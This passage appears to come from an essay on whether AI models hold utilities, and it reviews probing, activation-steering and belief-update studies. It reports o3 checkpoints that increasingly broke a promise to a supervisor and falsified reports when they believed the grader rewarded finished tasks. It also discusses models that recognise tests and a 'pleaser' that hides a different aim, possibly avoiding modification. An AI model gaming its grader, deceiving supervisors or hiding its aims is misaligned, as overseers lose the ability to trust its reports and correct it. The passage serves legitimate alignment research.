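Some of this argument is weaker for AI systems than for people. The factual part depends on human psychology, and a capable model might satisfy the axioms much more closely than people do. We can also inspect and modify a neural network, so we can investigate how its choices relate to its internal states. And a definition is harmless if we only want a behavioural objective. However, the Holmes case still applies, and the pleaser is a practical version of it. The pleaser's preferences fit one set of desires, but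 it actually aims at something else.

### Reading a utility from a model's activations

Researchers have begun to look for fitted utilities inside language models. While a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total matches something they have already measured, then test the probe on new examples.

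Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's fitted utility from the model's activations on a description of that outcome. They then used the probes' outputs to predict which of two outcomes the model would choose. In larger models, these predictions were nearly as accurate as those made from the fitted utilities. The researchers took this to suggest that the models contain representations of utility.

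But a probe can find information that the model never uses. The rule-following robot chooses by counting bends and lights, but it also reads the probabilities stated in each question, so they are somewhere in its memory. Expected utility is a weighted sum of those probabilities, so a linear probe trained on the robot's choices would recover it almost perfectly for every route, even though the robot has never calculated it. In a language model, a probe might similarly combine the number of lives saved, the sum of money and the tone of the description into a utility that the model never calculates.

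One way to check whether a probe detects more than the content of the options is to compare it with a probe on a system that reads the same text but doesn't make the choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to carry out. They fitted utilities to the choices and trained probes to predict those utilities. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On tasks from topics the probes had not seen, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. Probes on a separate model that only encodes the content of text did worse, so the content of the tasks doesn't account for all of the original probes' accuracy.

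They then changed Gemma's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, and recorded the probe's score while Gemma processed a reply that carried out the request. The harmful versions normally scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones, but they scored 1.15 points higher when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. With the text-encoder probe, the harmful versions scored lower in both cases. A probe that only picked up what the tasks were about should not have reversed, so this is good evidence that the activations reflect how Gemma evaluates a task in its current role. Since the same model can play characters with conflicting preferences, the result also raises the question of whether the utilities belong to the model or to the character.

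### Changing the activations

To find out whether a representation drives choices, researchers can change it and see whether the choices change. In *activation steering*, they add a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's activations while it runs. Gilg and colleagues used the probe's weights as the pattern. They added it while Gemma read one task in a pair, subtracted it while Gemma read the other, and recorded which task it carried out. As they raised the strength from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of replies in which Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. The added or subtracted pattern never exceeded 6% of the typical size of the activations, and random patterns of the same size had no effect.

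The same method produced no comparable swing in Qwen, even though the probe had predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that changing the representation a probe reads will change the choice. Qwen may still use the representation, however. Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering a single layer may work differently in Qwen, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks.

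The result for Gemma also has limits. Steering can push a model into a state it would never reach on its own, just as we could turn the robot by grabbing its wheels without learning how it normally picks a road. Gilg and colleagues found several unrelated patterns that track Gemma's preferences, and they don't claim that their pattern is the only one that matters. Gemma chose between tasks, not lotteries, so the pattern could represent any score that rises with utility, such as v in the geometric mean.

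Changing a robot's stored utilities and then offering it lotteries could test whether it averages them. If it does, raising the utility of arriving late from 0.8 to 0.9 should shift all its choices that involve arriving late by a predictable amount. The robot should become indifferent between arriving late and a lottery with a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of being destroyed. An even chance of arriving late or being destroyed should become as good as a 45% chance of arriving on time, instead of 40%. If the robot looked up its choices in a table, editing one entry would change only one choice. If it used the geometric mean, raising a stored score by a fixed amount would shift the indifference probability much more for a low-scoring outcome than for a high-scoring one.

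Other experiments show that representations of value can affect one kind of behaviour and not another. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a pattern related to how well a model thinks its work is going. Steering along it changes how confident the model says it is and how often it goes back to correct itself. But raising the value of an option while the model reads the user's message doesn't make the model pick that option more often. *BACH-V* (2026) reports that amplifying the representation of a human value makes a model see that value in more of the texts it judges and shifts its decisions. This is evidence that the representation has a causal influence, though a concept can affect how a model interprets a situation without being one of its goals.

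Steering a model while it writes also changes the words, so the model may later respond simply to what it has written. Berg and Kaiser (2026) avoided this problem in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They asked unsteered models to describe their experience in two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and to write about each six times. They then had the model process the finished text again, and added a pattern for positive or negative feelings only during the passages about one zone. A language model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed in a key-value cache, so the steering changed these stored results but not the visible text. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

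More positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. The effect was robust in five of seven open-weight models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Random patterns had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Berg and Kaiser compared the training stages of one model, OLMo-2-32B. The effect was almost absent before the developers trained it to follow instructions, and appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

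These models based their choices on a trace that someone reading the conversation couldn't see. The trace may not have been a record of how the model itself felt, because the effect was about the same size when the passages described another person's visit, and steering also changed which zone the model expected a stranger to choose. The trace seems to mark the zone as good or bad for anyone, which is closer to a judgement about the zone than to a goal, although the judgement does influence the choice.

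### Changing what a model believes

None of this would identify the pleaser. The four utilities are in its memory and drive its choices, so steering them would change those choices as expected. The pleaser differs from the planner in how it responds to news about its evaluators.

Language models have a version of this problem. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. A model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believe, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

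The researchers trained models on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers that described a grader's preferences as established fact. The documents never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the models had no examples of that behaviour to copy. Telling a model what the grader wants wouldn't work well, because a capable model may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers hope to see.

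In early experiments they taught a model only one party's preference, and the results were misleading. A model that learned that the grader likes a certain style of code might adopt the style because it assumed that users would like it too. They therefore always gave two parties opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants some feature f and the company's leadership wants the alternative, and another copy learned the reverse. If r₁ is how often the first copy's work has the feature and r₂ is how often the second copy's does, the measure is

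gap = ln[r₁/(1 − r₁)] − ln[r₂/(1 − r₂)].

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. General effects of the training, such as making the model think about f more often, should affect both copies and largely cancel out.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it was right about the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

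They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
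|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader rewards. The copy that believed the grader rewards finished tasks was about as dishonest as the model had been before it read any of the documents. Nearly all of the difference came from the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty, which became more honest. The gap between the copies also widened during training in a second test, about falsifying reports, and in choices of programming style unrelated to honesty. When neither of the two parties was the grader, the gaps changed much less. This suggests that the model had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authorities in general.

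The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents might also change a model in unintended ways. The method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to serve a hidden aim, such as avoiding modification. The second model would also follow the grader for as long as the grader had power over it.

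The same design would suit a utility questionnaire. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders reward cautious answers about gambles while users prefer bold ones, teach another copy the reverse, and fit utilities to both. If the indifference probabilities moved with the graders' supposed wishes, the fitted function would mostly describe what the model thinks graders want. The design could also help explain why models wrote no better when a sponsor promised to fund an outcome they had ranked highly. If models that had learned to believe in the sponsor wrote better essays for the outcomes they preferred, disbelief probably explains the earlier result. If nothing changed, the models might still not have believed in the sponsor. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often recall the documents when asked directly but failed to use them in a task, so researchers would have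 to check for this before concluding that the models don't care about the outcomes.
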